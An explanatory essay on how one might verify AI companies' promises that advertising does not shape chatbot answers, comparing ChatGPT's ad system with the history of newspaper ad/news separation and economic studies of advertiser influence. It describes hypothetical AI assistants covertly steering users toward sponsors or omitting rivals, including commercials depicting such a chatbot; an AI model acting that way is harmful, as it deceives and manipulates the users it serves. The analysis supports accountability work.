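# Verifying that commercial interests do not shape an AI assistant's answers

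## What AI companies promise about advertising and answers

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known AI assistant, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's October 2026 announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Such a service is expensive to run, and many of its users pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI began placing advertisements beneath the answers that people on its free and cheapest plans receive, and promised that the advertisements would not affect those answers. Some rivals also sell advertising around their assistants, but Anthropic promises to keep advertising out of its assistant, Claude.

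A company makes a separation promise when it states publicly that revenue does not affect the substance of its assistant's answers. It promises to keep out commercial influence, meaning a change in what the assistant says or does that serves someone's revenue and would not have happened without that interest. Users never see the systems that determine whether the company keeps its promise.

### How an assistant produces an answer

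An AI assistant uses a language model, a large neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the choice is partly random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

The probabilities come from training. The company first adjusts the model on a huge amount of text until it predicts that text well. People or other models then rate sample answers, and the company uses those ratings to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This later stage shapes how the model gives advice, including what it recommends and how warmly. Both stages happen before a user types a question, and they affect every conversation afterwards.

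When a user asks a question, the company's software combines standing instructions that users normally do not see, the conversation so far, and sometimes notes saved from earlier conversations. If the question calls for fresh information, the software also searches the web or a product catalogue and adds what it finds. The model generates its answer from all of this text.

A company could favor its sponsors at any of these points, by rewarding mentions of them during training, naming them in the standing instructions, or ranking their pages higher in the search. It could also sell influence over the wording of answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, review academic designs for doing so, including auctions in which advertisers compete over the generated text piece by piece. As of May 2026, they knew of no publicly documented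 product that auctions space inside generated text. The ads that companies had documented were labelled and separate from the assistant's own prose. Sellers can also try to influence answers from outside, by writing web pages and product descriptions that assistants tend to pick up. Qiu and Mei treat this as a separate security problem because the company that runs the assistant takes no part in it.

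### How an ad reaches the space below the answer

The ad system is the software that selects, ranks, shows and measures paid placements. An advertiser on ChatGPT supplies a headline, a short text, an image and a link, and can add "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. It also sets a maximum bid, per thousand views or per click. OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests starting at three to five dollars a click. Advertisers can instead ask the system to aim for conversions, which are purchases or other actions that tracking tools record on the advertiser's site. Some bids now arrive through outside ad-buying software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, from November 2026.

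EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and uses them to look up ads that might fit. A language model trained for this task then interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. Filters remove ads that break policy, don't match their target audience, duplicate one another or have used up their budget. An auction, not the model, determines which ad wins and what it costs. A last check drops any ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display, and another model writes a neutral line to introduce the ad.

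Qiu and Mei describe the auction as a relevance-weighted, second-price one. OpenAI's public guides do not give its exact formula, but in the textbook version, each bid is multiplied by the ad's relevance score, and the highest result wins. If one advertiser bids $4 with a relevance score of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins. It pays just enough to have tied with its rival, which is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50.

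EconoTimes reported that ChatGPT's ad system runs on separate services, models and code from those that produce the reply, so a delay or outage in the ad system does not hold up the answer. If that is accurate, it is useful evidence that the answer does not wait on the ad system's output. It is not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model that writes the answer.

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI published five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) on January 16, before it had shown any ads. In one, "mission alignment", the company promises to pursue advertising only in support of its mission and of wider access to AI. In another, "conversation privacy", it promises to keep chats from advertisers and never sell them user data. Under "choice and control", users can turn off personalisation, clear their ad data and always have some way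 to avoid ads. Under "long-term value", OpenAI commits to putting trust and user experience above revenue, and to not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT.

The remaining principle is the separation promise, which OpenAI calls "answer independence". It begins, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI adds that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled. It repeated the principle in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), when the test began, and has restated it at each large expansion since.

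OpenAI's help page for users, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains the separation in more detail. It says that ads run on "separate systems" from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads on the user's screen, meaning they are not in the text the model works from. The exception is a menu item called "Ask ChatGPT", which lets a user give the model a particular ad and ask about it. That exchange can come up in later chats if the user has let ChatGPT refer to past conversations. Hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes a slightly different wording that an OpenAI executive, Asad Awan, gave reporters: ads "do not influence the core organic model". These statements do not all promise the same thing, so anyone testing them has to consider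 each one separately.

The promise covers only the influence of ads on answers, and OpenAI does use conversations to choose ads. In February the company said that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Its help page adds that, for users who have personalised ads switched on, the signals include the current thread, "including personalized model responses", so the assistant's answer helps determine which ad appears beneath it. If users switch personalisation off, OpenAI stops using past chats and ad history to select ads but still uses the current thread. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

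This arrangement is compatible with answer independence, but it gives OpenAI a financial interest in what the answers contain. If a user vaguely complains of back pain at work, a reply comparing office chairs creates a better advertising opportunity than one suggesting the user get up more often. This interest exists even if the ad system and the chat model are not connected. It could affect answers if someone at the company noticed which kinds earn more and let that knowledge influence the next model.

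### From one country to 89

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Ads went live in Canada, Australia and New Zealand on April 16 and 17, as The Keyword reported from OpenAI's release notes. By August 11 they had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, including Germany, France, Spain and Italy. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan followed from September 23, bringing the total above 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. On October 21 the company added 26 more, for a total of 89, and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

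The wording of the promise stayed nearly constant while the product changed. In February, OpenAI said that when several advertisers competed, it would put the most relevant ad first. By October, the help page listed relevance and advertisers' bids together, and described selection by "expected relevance and outcomes". The page also refers to ads for people who are not logged in, whom the first test excluded. In September, the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as conversations with a business-sponsored agent that open when a user clicks an ad. OpenAI also did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Any check of the promise therefore applies only to one version of the product, in one place, at one date.

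### What the other companies say

Qiu and Mei collected the main companies' official positions as of May 2026. The table gives those of OpenAI's competitors, any of which may have changed since.

| Assistant | Commercial content | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews (generated summaries in Google Search) | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | Ads go through Google's existing auction and ranking systems |
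| Microsoft Copilot | An ad block below the answer | The whole conversation in a session can trigger an ad; an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Meta AI | A shopping mode | Conversations may personalise ads across Meta's platforms; no disclosure of paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | An algorithm ranks the listings; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
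| Claude | None | No sponsored links beside chats, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placements |

Google's search summaries and its Gemini app need separate treatment. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in the app, which did not commit it to keeping ads out. Soon after the ChatGPT test began, Quartz reported that Google had signalled that Gemini would eventually carry ads. In May, Qiu and Mei still found no official documentation of paid ads in the app.

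Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but has since dropped the format. An advertiser paid for one of the suggested questions under an answer, and Perplexity's own system wrote the reply if the user clicked. In early 2026 its executives told a media roundtable that ads risk making users "start doubting everything", Quartz reported, and the company turned to subscriptions and business customers. The sponsored questions were labeled and the advertisers did not write the replies, much as in OpenAI's scheme today, so the executives were apparently worried that a visible ad makes users trust everything around it less.

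Anthropic's argument for having no ads, as Quartz summarised it, is that even well-behaved ads create pressure to optimise for engagement, which is a poor stand-in for usefulness. The company made the point in four Super Bowl commercials, in which a chatbot steered people who had asked for help towards sponsored products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them "clearly dishonest", and they do depict something OpenAI had promised not to do. The commercials also benefited Anthropic's business, with Claude's app rising from 41st to 7th place in the US App Store in the days after the game.

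One part of a promise to carry no ads is easier to check, because anyone can look for a sponsored link, but the rest is as hard to confirm as OpenAI's promise. Anthropic has no advertisers to please, but it has products to sell, and Qiu and Mei count both paid advertising and a platform's favouring its own products as sources of commercial influence.

### The companies' case

OpenAI's main argument is that ads support access by paying for part of the large amount of computing needed to serve more than a billion people for free. By August 31, 2026, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). People who dislike ads can buy a higher plan, or stay on the Free plan without ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Without ads, the free product may well be worse or not exist,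 and people who cannot pay would lose the most.

The second argument is that letting sponsors influence answers would be bad for business. People bring ChatGPT their work, purchases and private troubles because they trust its answers. If the influence became public, many could leave for a competitor within minutes, and the advertisers would lose the audience they had paid for. OpenAI also points out that it does not depend on ads alone, because subscriptions and business customers already bring in substantial revenue.

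This incentive is probably strong enough to deter anything crude, such as writing a sponsor's name into the standing instructions, but it is weaker against influence that nobody notices. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads, and low rates of dismissal. Those figures describe how users feel, and they could stay the same even if the promise did not hold. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which people often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's replies, and could rate those replies at least as helpful as ad-free ones.

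### Why one answer cannot settle it

A reader might hope to judge the matter by looking closely at what the assistant wrote. The difficulty is that commercial influence is a difference between two answers, and the reader has only one of them. Qiu and Mei put this in a formula. Let *x* be a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation and *π* some commercial intervention in how the answer comes about. The influence is then

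P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*),

that is, the probability that the assistant recommends the product when the intervention is in place, minus the probability when there is none and everything else is the same. Suppose an assistant would recommend a certain brand of running shoe in 30% of its answers to a question, and a commercial interest raises that to 36%. Across millions of conversations the extra six points are worth a lot of money. But a user who gets an answer naming the brand has learned almost nothing, because such an answer is only 1.2 times as likely with the influence as without it.

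The ad system selects ads based on the conversation, including the assistant's replies, so an answer about a particular shoe will tend to attract ads for that shoe even if advertising has no influence on the answers. Seeing such an ad directly beneath the answer therefore doesn't strengthen the case that advertising influenced the answer. The absence of an ad doesn't rule out influence either, since a model that had acquired a preference for sponsors in training would favor them whether or not an ad appeared.

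Much of the influence a sponsor might want would not be visible in an answer's text. An answer can omit a cheaper rival, describe one product's faults more gently than another's, or steer the user towards buying something when a repair would have been enough, even if every sentence in it is true. A reader who doesn't know what an uninfluenced answer would have contained cannot tell what was left out or changed.

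The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* made a related objection in January 2026, before the first ad ran. It argued that without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, users cannot audit whether a company has tilted responses towards one product. Labels on ads do not show whether this has happened. Neither does putting the same question to a free account with ads and a paid account without them if both run on the same model, because any preference introduced in training will appear in both answers.

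## How newspapers separated advertising from news, and how the separation weakened

Newspapers promised to keep advertising separate from news long before AI companies made a similar promise. In the late twentieth century advertisers supplied about 80% of the revenue of most American papers, but reporters had to write about those advertisers as they would about anyone else. Readers could not compare an article with the one that would have run without the advertiser. Publishers and editors tried to earn their trust with a set of rules and habits that journalists call "the wall". It worked well at some papers and badly at others, and reporters wrote a great deal about its failures.

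### Building the wall

Merritt (2005), in *Breaching the wall*, notes that nineteenth-century publishers did not separate advertising from news, and that the public widely reviled their papers as servants of big money. By the 1930s a few wealthy owners, among them Robert McCormick of the Chicago Tribune and Henry Luce of the magazine company Time Inc., were declaring their independence from commercial pressure. Merritt, who spent 42 years at the Knight and Knight Ridder newspapers, does not claim to know why this happened then. Part of the explanation may be that advertising's share of newspaper revenue rose from less than half in the nineteenth century to about two-thirds by the 1920s.

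McCormick took the metaphor almost literally. Journalists and business staff in the Tribune building rode separate elevators, and the general manager, who ran the business side, spoke to nobody in the newsroom except the editor. An ad salesman with an unhappy client had no reporter to pressure. The reporting line was a more important barrier, because reporters answered to editors and the people who sold advertising could not hire, fire or promote any writer.

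In 1991 The News & Observer of Raleigh, North Carolina, moved its irreverent car critic, Dan Neil, from the newsroom to the classified advertising department. He went on writing as sharply as before, and nobody edited his copy. Eventually the local car dealers tired of him, and the paper told him to show his reviews to the advertising manager before publication. He refused, and the paper fired him. Until then, anyone judging the new arrangement by his columns would have found nothing wrong with it.

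Luce was at first the owner, editor and publisher of Time Inc. He gave each magazine its own publisher alongside its editor only after about 15 years, according to Time's *Nation: He Ran the Course*. The company came to call the editorial side "church" and the business side "state". Andrew Heiskell, a former head of the business side, told an oral historian at Columbia University that Luce was trying to build a structure that would stay balanced after he was gone. The editors could take a dispute to the board of directors. An interview that Columbia University published in 2006 describes that right as important mainly as a symbol that the editors "were not subservient to the business people".

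Heiskell and the editor-in-chief, Hedley Donovan, settled most disputes in private, without the board. Heiskell told Columbia University, "Nobody knew what happened in the room when the door was closed". This may have been sensible for the company, since an editor-in-chief with equal standing could refuse a request without a public fight. But nobody outside the room could find out how often the business side had made requests, or how often they had been granted.

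Professional codes put some of the rules in writing. The American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME) has published guidelines since 1982. ASME (2015) bars editors from trading coverage for advertising, submitting articles to advertisers for approval or holding a financial interest in companies they cover, and requires them to label any ad that looks like an article. The US Federal Trade Commission has also called for disclosure of such ads since 1968, and a US postal statute requires periodicals to mark paid editorial matter as advertising. Readers can check a magazine for these labels, but they can't tell from reading it whether an editor traded coverage for advertising.

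ASME's penalty is exclusion from its prizes. Its *Call for Entries 2026* warns that ASME may disqualify entries that break the guidelines. This gives editors who want a prize a reason to comply, provided ASME is willing to act. In 2005, The New Yorker published an issue with the retailer Target as its only advertiser and did not explain the arrangement in a letter to readers. The columnist Lewis Lazare wanted ASME to punish the magazine. Poynter's *Lazare scolds ASME for not reprimanding New Yorker mag* reports his complaint that ASME had all but given up its commitment to high standards.

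### Who kept watch

Most of the people who enforced the separation worked for the newspapers. It is hard to say how well they did, and their own accounts are mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Journalism Is a Very Different Business* reported a 1999 survey of 105 newspaper editors and 60 publishers. More than 80% said a paper should never kill, delay or alter a story because it might hurt an advertiser. But 19% of the publishers and 11% of the editors thought it acceptable to consider killing or holding such a story, and about 9% of the whole sample said they had killed or altered one, though people tend to underreport such conduct.

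Some papers employed an ombudsman, or public editor, to investigate readers' complaints and publish the findings. The Louisville Courier-Journal appointed the first at an American newspaper in 1967. The New York Times did not appoint one until 2003, after fabrications by its reporter Jayson Blair had badly embarrassed it. A good public editor could ask a colleague why a story had run and print the answer even if it was unwelcome, and few other monitors had both that access and that freedom. But public editors worked mainly from complaints, and readers seldom complain about a dropped article when they don't know it was dropped.

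Rival reporters had a stronger motive to expose a breach but needed someone inside to talk. A newspaper's own staff knew more and could revolt, at some risk to their careers. Angry advertisers also supplied evidence, unintentionally, when they moved their advertising elsewhere. Home builders withdrew a million dollars or more of advertising from the Chicago Tribune after it reported that they exaggerated in their brochures, and the paper continued its coverage. That is better evidence of independence than any code, because the Tribune lost revenue, but it is evidence only about the stories that ran. Not every paper was so firm. Campbell (2000), in *After the Wall*, recounts how car dealers boycotted the San Jose Mercury News over a guide to negotiating a better price. The publisher eventually apologised publicly to the dealers, although the Federal Trade Commission accused them of an illegal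 boycott.

Outside auditors checked newspapers' circulation, but not their independence from advertisers. The Audit Bureau of Circulations, founded in 1914 and now called the Alliance for Audited Media, verified sales figures for advertisers, who paid according to circulation and did not trust publishers to count it themselves. An auditor could certify that a paper had 400,000 buyers without knowing how it chose its stories. Readers would have gained from a check on independence, but they lacked the advertisers' bargaining power.

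Newsroom certification began about a century later, when Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, launched the Journalism Trust Initiative in 2018. Its standard followed in 2019. A news organisation answers detailed questions about its ownership, income and editorial rules, publishes the answers, and can then have an independent auditor verify them. Because the auditor examines policies and procedures, a certificate can support the claim that a newsroom has a rule against advertiser interference and a process for applying it, but it does not prove that no advertiser has ever changed an article.

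### The Staples Center affair

The best-documented failure of the wall between advertising and news was at the Los Angeles Times in 1999. In 1995 its parent company, Times Mirror, had hired Mark Willes, a cereal executive from General Mills, as chief executive. The paper's profit margin had fallen from the mid-twenties to 6.5%, and Willes thought the wall was one of the things holding it back. He promised to take it down with "a bazooka, if necessary", made himself publisher for a time, and gave sections of the paper business managers who worked beside their editors. Many journalists were horrified, but Prochnau (2000), in *Down and Out in L.A.*, found that by early 1999 Willes had more support in the newsroom than in any other department, because he promised growth to people who worried about the future of their profession.

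In 1998 the Los Angeles Times article *Cooperation Within Times Viewed With Trepidation* described journalists' worries about the new arrangement. The paper's editor, Michael Parks, whom many people saw as the safeguard against the problems they feared, answered that an editor who did not know right from wrong, or lacked the courage to act on it, was in the wrong job.

The deal involved Staples Center, a sports arena then under construction in downtown Los Angeles. The arena's president wanted large companies to become "founding partners" at two to three million dollars a year each, which was more than the Los Angeles Times would pay. According to *Crossing the Line* (1999), the newspaper's own inquiry into the affair, they compromised, and the Times agreed to provide about $1.6 million a year for five years: $800,000 in cash, $500,000 in free advertising, and an estimated $300,000 from joint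 projects. Clause 5d of the contract gave an example of a joint project, a special section of the newspaper to mark the arena's opening.

On October 10, 1999, the Los Angeles Times devoted a 168-page issue of its Sunday magazine to Staples Center. The paper had agreed to give the arena half of the profit from the issue's advertising. The journalists who wrote the articles said afterwards that they had not known about the agreement.

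Editors had come close to learning of the profit-sharing on March 4, when two managing editors attended a meeting about the coverage held by two business executives. The executives believed someone had mentioned the profit-sharing, but the editors insisted nobody had proposed it to them for the magazine. Most of those present agreed that copies of the 23-page contract were available or handed around, and one of the editors remembered receiving a copy and not looking at it. Parks didn't read the contract at the time either. "They don't read our stories," he said. "I don't read their contracts." He didn't read it after the scandal either.

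Parks thought he had learned of the arrangement in mid-September, probably on the 14th, and said he told the publisher, Kathryn Downing, that it was unacceptable. He had at first told his staff that the magazine was already printed by then, but the printer's dates show that most of the pages were printed between September 21 and 26. Parks and Downing could have stopped the run or put a note to readers in the paper, but they did neither.

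Two local papers reported the deal first, the Los Angeles Business Journal on October 11 and New Times, in more detail, on October 21, but the revolt began only after The New York Times covered the story on October 26. More than 300 Los Angeles Times journalists signed a petition demanding an apology and a review of the paper's other financial relationships. A week later an editor read the newsroom a letter from Otis Chandler, the retired publisher who had made the paper great, which called the deal "unbelievably stupid and unprofessional". Downing apologised. The money from the deal was trivial to a paper that took in almost a billion dollars of advertising a year.

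Downing said she had deliberately kept the arrangement from Parks, reasoning that if nobody in the newsroom knew of it, nobody could doubt the independence of the coverage. A writer who is unaware of a payment cannot consciously write to please whoever made it, and OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it points out that ChatGPT cannot by default see the ads on a user's screen. But in Los Angeles the people who did know about the payment also helped decide that there should be a special publication and what form it should take. Parks said he chose the magazine for journalistic reasons, because the arena mattered to the revival of downtown. He overruled John Lindsay, the managing editor who oversaw the magazine and who said he had warned against publishing an editorial section on a business partner. Even a careful reader could not tell from the articles whether Parks would have made the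 same choice without the contract.

The staff asked for a full and independent investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Otis Chandler Assails Times’ Top Executives Amid Controversy*. Parks gave the job to David Shaw, the paper's media critic, who spent six weeks on it and interviewed more than 125 people, some of them four or five times. George Cotliar, a retired managing editor, edited the report, and only three production editors chosen by him and Shaw saw it before publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done*. The editor, the publisher and the chief executive did not see it until it was published. Shaw compared what people remembered with the contract, internal memos, the printer's schedule, and a meeting agenda that listed the "revenue share commitment". Much of what the public knows about the affair comes from his report.

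The report had limits. OC Weekly, a rival, objected that the Times had chosen a long-serving employee over an outsider, and that management still refused to release the exact terms of the deal. The editor of the Business Journal disputed Shaw's assertion that few Times journalists read his paper, noting that the Times and its parent company held 57 subscriptions. Shaw also quoted an editor who had seen many "incursions over the line", without identifying any. The day before the report appeared, Downing and Parks told readers that they had found "a handful of situations" inconsistent with journalistic independence and were correcting them, but they named none. Although the public learned a great deal about one improper deal, it learned almost nothing about how common such deals had been.

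In January 2000 the Times created a post for an editor to oversee new guidelines on cooperation between the newsroom and the business side. Larger changes came when the Chandler family sold Times Mirror to the Tribune Company without telling Willes, who left along with Downing. By 2003 a new editor, John Carroll, had restored the separation between news and advertising. Carroll hired Dan Neil, the car critic from Raleigh, who won a Pulitzer Prize the next year. Neil told Merritt, "I'm not allowed to talk to anybody in the advertising department."

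### How the separation weakened

Few papers could afford to follow Carroll's example for long. American newspapers lost more than half their advertising revenue between 2006 and 2014, and publishers looked for ways to offer advertisers more than an ordinary banner ad. One was native advertising, paid material in the style of the articles around it.

On January 14, 2013, The Atlantic's website ran an article celebrating the Church of Scientology and its leader, David Miscavige. The church had paid for it, and the magazine had labelled it "Sponsor Content". Readers soon noticed that the comments underneath were suspiciously positive. The magazine's marketing staff had been moderating them. The Atlantic took the article down that night, admitted that it had "screwed up", and rewrote its advertising rules. Readers could tell from the label who had paid for the article, but not that the same commercial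 interest governed the comments, which looked like a space for readers.

ASME loosened its guidelines as the practice spread. The 2014 edition forbade ads on magazine covers, but the 2015 edition has no such ban, and ASME described the change as a shift from rules to principles. Earlier editions also told editors not to work on advertising, while the 2015 edition advised them to "avoid working with and reporting on the same marketers". *ASME native ad fracas may reflect added squeeze on editorial integrity*, published by the American Society of Business Publication Editors, reports the reply of ASME's chief executive, Sid Holt, to critics. He said that ASME does not endorse editors working on ads, but that setting publishers' employment policies is not its business. Holt has a fair point about ASME's authority, but the new wording makes it harder for an outsider to establish a violation,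 because "avoid" leaves room for argument even when an editor has clearly worked on an ad.

The most thorough reversal took place at Time Inc., which announced on October 31, 2013 that it was abolishing the post of editor-in-chief and that its editors would report to the business executives who ran their divisions (Time Inc., 2013). Norman Pearlstine, a former editor-in-chief, returned as "chief content officer", overseeing editorial policies but with only an indirect, "dotted-line" responsibility for the editors. Fortune (2013) reported that he could fire a magazine's editor but needed the division president's agreement to hire a new one. Pearlstine told Primack (2013), in *Why Norm Pearlstine returned to Time Inc*, that protecting editorial independence remained an important part of the job. He also wanted to be a partner to the chief executive, Joe Ripp, and had taken an office in Ripp's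 suite to make that easier. Ripp defended the change by saying that a church does not work so well if "nobody shows up", a remark repeated in Adweek's *A Ripp-Roaring Time Inc. Yarn*.

The following August, the website Gawker published a Time Inc. spreadsheet that scored writers and editors at the website of Sports Illustrated from one to ten on several qualities, including whether their work was "beneficial to advertiser relationship". One writer scored ten on that measure and another two, according to CNNMoney's *One way Time Inc. judges writers* (2014). Segal (2014) reported in *Time Inc. rated writers on ad value, leaked spreadsheet shows* that the journalists' union demanded arbitration, saying the company had used the rankings to decide whom to lay off. Pearlstine thought the matter less damning than it looked. So did a former colleague of his, who noted in ASBPE's *Mentioning advertisers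 in SI.com staff evaluations was wrong, but hardly the scandal* that the wording did not refer to any particular company. Nobody has shown that a writer lost a job for criticising a named sponsor, but a score like this can influence coverage without any instruction about a sponsor. Writers who learn that it affects their jobs have a reason to choose subjects advertisers like, and if the low scorers leave, the staff's output shifts in the same direction even if no individual writes differently. Training a language model on ratings can similarly shift its answers towards what the ratings reward.

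Fortune (2016) reported in July that Alan Murray would succeed Pearlstine as chief content officer and that all of Time Inc.'s US editors would report to him. This gave the editors a boss on the editorial side again but did not restore their old distance from the business side. The same reorganisation promoted a company studio that offered brands Time Inc.'s "editorial know-how", and when Pearlstine retired, Time Inc. thanked him for helping to break down "historical barriers" between editors and business staff.

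Meanwhile, newspapers were eliminating the jobs of the people they had employed to monitor them. The Washington Post replaced its ombudsman with a less independent reader representative in 2013. The New York Times abolished its public editor in 2017, and its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers on social media now did the job more forcefully than one person could. Those readers are quick to find mistakes in published articles, but they cannot question editors in the newsroom about an article that was dropped.

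For *"We no longer live in a time of separation"*, first published in 2018, Alessio Cornia, Annika Sehl and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen conducted 41 interviews with editors and managers at 12 newspapers and commercial broadcasters in six European countries. They found that separation was no longer as central as it had been, and that both editors and managers were promoting a new norm of collaboration, adaptation and thinking about the business. Such interviews show what people in charge regard as proper and how they justify it, but not whether any advertiser received gentler coverage.

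### The case for working together

Willes drew a different lesson from the Staples affair than most of his critics, who took the opposite view. He said the deal happened because people failed to talk to one another, and that an editor who had heard about it in time would have stopped it. An editor who makes a point of never reading contracts is indeed poorly placed to object to a term such as clause 5d. Even the outside editors Shaw interviewed gave Willes some support, as they all said such a deal could not happen at their paper because the two sides communicated well. A journalist writing for Poynter (2002), a journalism institute, also agreed that the separation had gone too far.

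Campbell found several papers where closer contact seemed to work. At the Star Tribune in Minneapolis, a liaison from the advertising department could reject a bad idea on the spot, and did so when someone proposed a front-page ad. Judith Roales, publisher of the St. Petersburg Times until 2000, made a commercial argument for leaving journalists in charge. The special sections her newsroom produced brought in $50,000 each on average, compared with $22,000 for those from the advertising and marketing departments. The comparison is rough, because the newsroom may have had better subjects.

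A newspaper must also stay solvent to remain independent, and editors who understand its finances may be able to find money in ways that do less harm. Jack Fuller, who ran Tribune's newspapers, told Campbell that if enough people join a discussion, somebody will say that an idea is wrong. He added that this works only where the culture is already right.

The March 4 meeting in Los Angeles counts against this view. Two managing editors were in the room, apparently with the contract within reach, but the profit-sharing did not register with them. John McKeon, the head of advertising, had worked in newspapers for more than 20 years and knew of the plan that month, yet his only objection was that it would not make enough money. Merritt thinks such meetings are inherently unequal. The business staff outnumber the editors and can put a dollar figure on their side of the argument, and the editors'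 own pay may depend on the same targets. In 1999, everyone at the Ledger-Enquirer in Columbus, Georgia, from the publisher to the janitor, received a $185 gift card from a department store that was a major advertiser, because the paper had beaten its profit target. The sum is too small to corrupt anybody, and the staff seemed to like being told how the business worked, but bigger bonuses tied to profit targets would give reporters a personal stake in the advertising.

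Journalists can therefore talk to the business side and remain independent, and talking may even help protect their independence, if someone in the discussion has the power to say no and doesn't lose money by doing so. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given newspaper meets those conditions.

### Measuring influence in what newspapers print

Economists have tried to get around the problem of access by looking for signs of advertisers' influence in large numbers of published articles. Simply comparing coverage of advertisers with coverage of other companies would be nearly useless, because a large company with popular products tends both to advertise more and to get more attention from journalists, even when advertising has no influence on them. Two studies stand out for how they dealt with this problem.

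In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz examined recommendations of mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares or bonds. Funds suit such a study because their fees and past returns are public, so researchers can compare similar funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz matched fund coverage from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines (Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney) and two newspapers (The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal) with what fund companies had previously spent on advertising in each publication.

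They then estimated whether advertising in a publication made a favourable mention there more likely, holding constant the fund's characteristics, the company's total advertising and its past mentions. Each control removes an innocent explanation: good funds attract praise on their merits, journalists already know the names of heavy advertisers, and a magazine may have liked a company's funds for years. For example, two companies might have equally good funds and each spend $2 million a year on ads, one mainly in Money and the other mainly elsewhere. If Money keeps recommending the first company's funds more often, and its earlier coverage does not account for the difference, advertising influence becomes a more plausible explanation.

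Reuter and Zitzewitz found this pattern in all three magazines but not in the two newspapers. The contrast strengthens their case, because if advertisers' funds had been better in some way that the data missed, the newspapers should have favoured them too. The study was not an experiment, however. A fund company may choose to advertise in a magazine because it expects favourable coverage there, and controlling for past mentions only partly addresses that. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that formal separation is enough, because one of the magazines, Money, belonged to Time Inc., which in those years still had an editor-in-chief and kept its editorial and business sides separate.

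Reuter and Zitzewitz also found that the recommended funds went on to earn about the same as the funds they estimated the magazines would have picked without advertisers' influence. Readers who followed the advice probably lost little. Advertising can evidently influence a recommendation without making it bad advice, so a check that measured only how well readers did would have missed the influence.

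In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen studied the harder problem of what newspapers leave out. They compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with those papers' coverage of safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Manufacturers and regulators announce recalls publicly, so the researchers had a list of events that each paper could have covered. Without that list, they could not have detected missing coverage.

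Beattie and his co-authors found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car makers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. Reader interest cannot easily explain this. A car maker is likely to advertise heavily where many people drive its cars, and those drivers are the ones who most want to hear about a defect, so a paper serving only its readers should cover that company's recalls more. The effect was weaker where papers competed with other newspapers for readers, and stronger where they competed with online platforms for advertising. The economists also found suggestive evidence that reduced coverage led to more road deaths, so these omissions, unlike those involving the funds, may have done serious harm.

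Neither study can show whether an advertiser influenced any particular article, or how. An order from the publisher, a hint from a salesman and a reporter's private caution would all produce the same statistics, so an editor could not use the results to identify which rule had failed.

### Which safeguards left evidence

Labels were the easiest part of the wall between advertising and news for an outsider to check, but they covered only the ads. Reporting lines were the next easiest. Time Inc. announced in a press release that its editors would answer to business executives, so anyone could date the change and ask what followed from it. Separate elevators and an editor's good character may have prevented more interference than labels or reporting lines did, but they gave outsiders nothing to check. Neither did Heiskell and Donovan's practice of settling their disputes in private.

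The most useful documents were ones the companies had never meant as safeguards. Shaw could test Parks's memory against a printer's schedule, and could trace the profit-sharing through a lawyer's draft clause and a typed agenda. The advertiser scores at Sports Illustrated were in a spreadsheet made for managers. Such records are valuable because the people who wrote them had no particular reason to reassure anyone, but they are also the records a company is least likely to hand over. Shaw got his only after a newsroom revolt, and the Sports Illustrated spreadsheet came out only through a labour dispute. Newspapers routinely published their public editors' columns, but only for as long as they chose to employ someone to write them.

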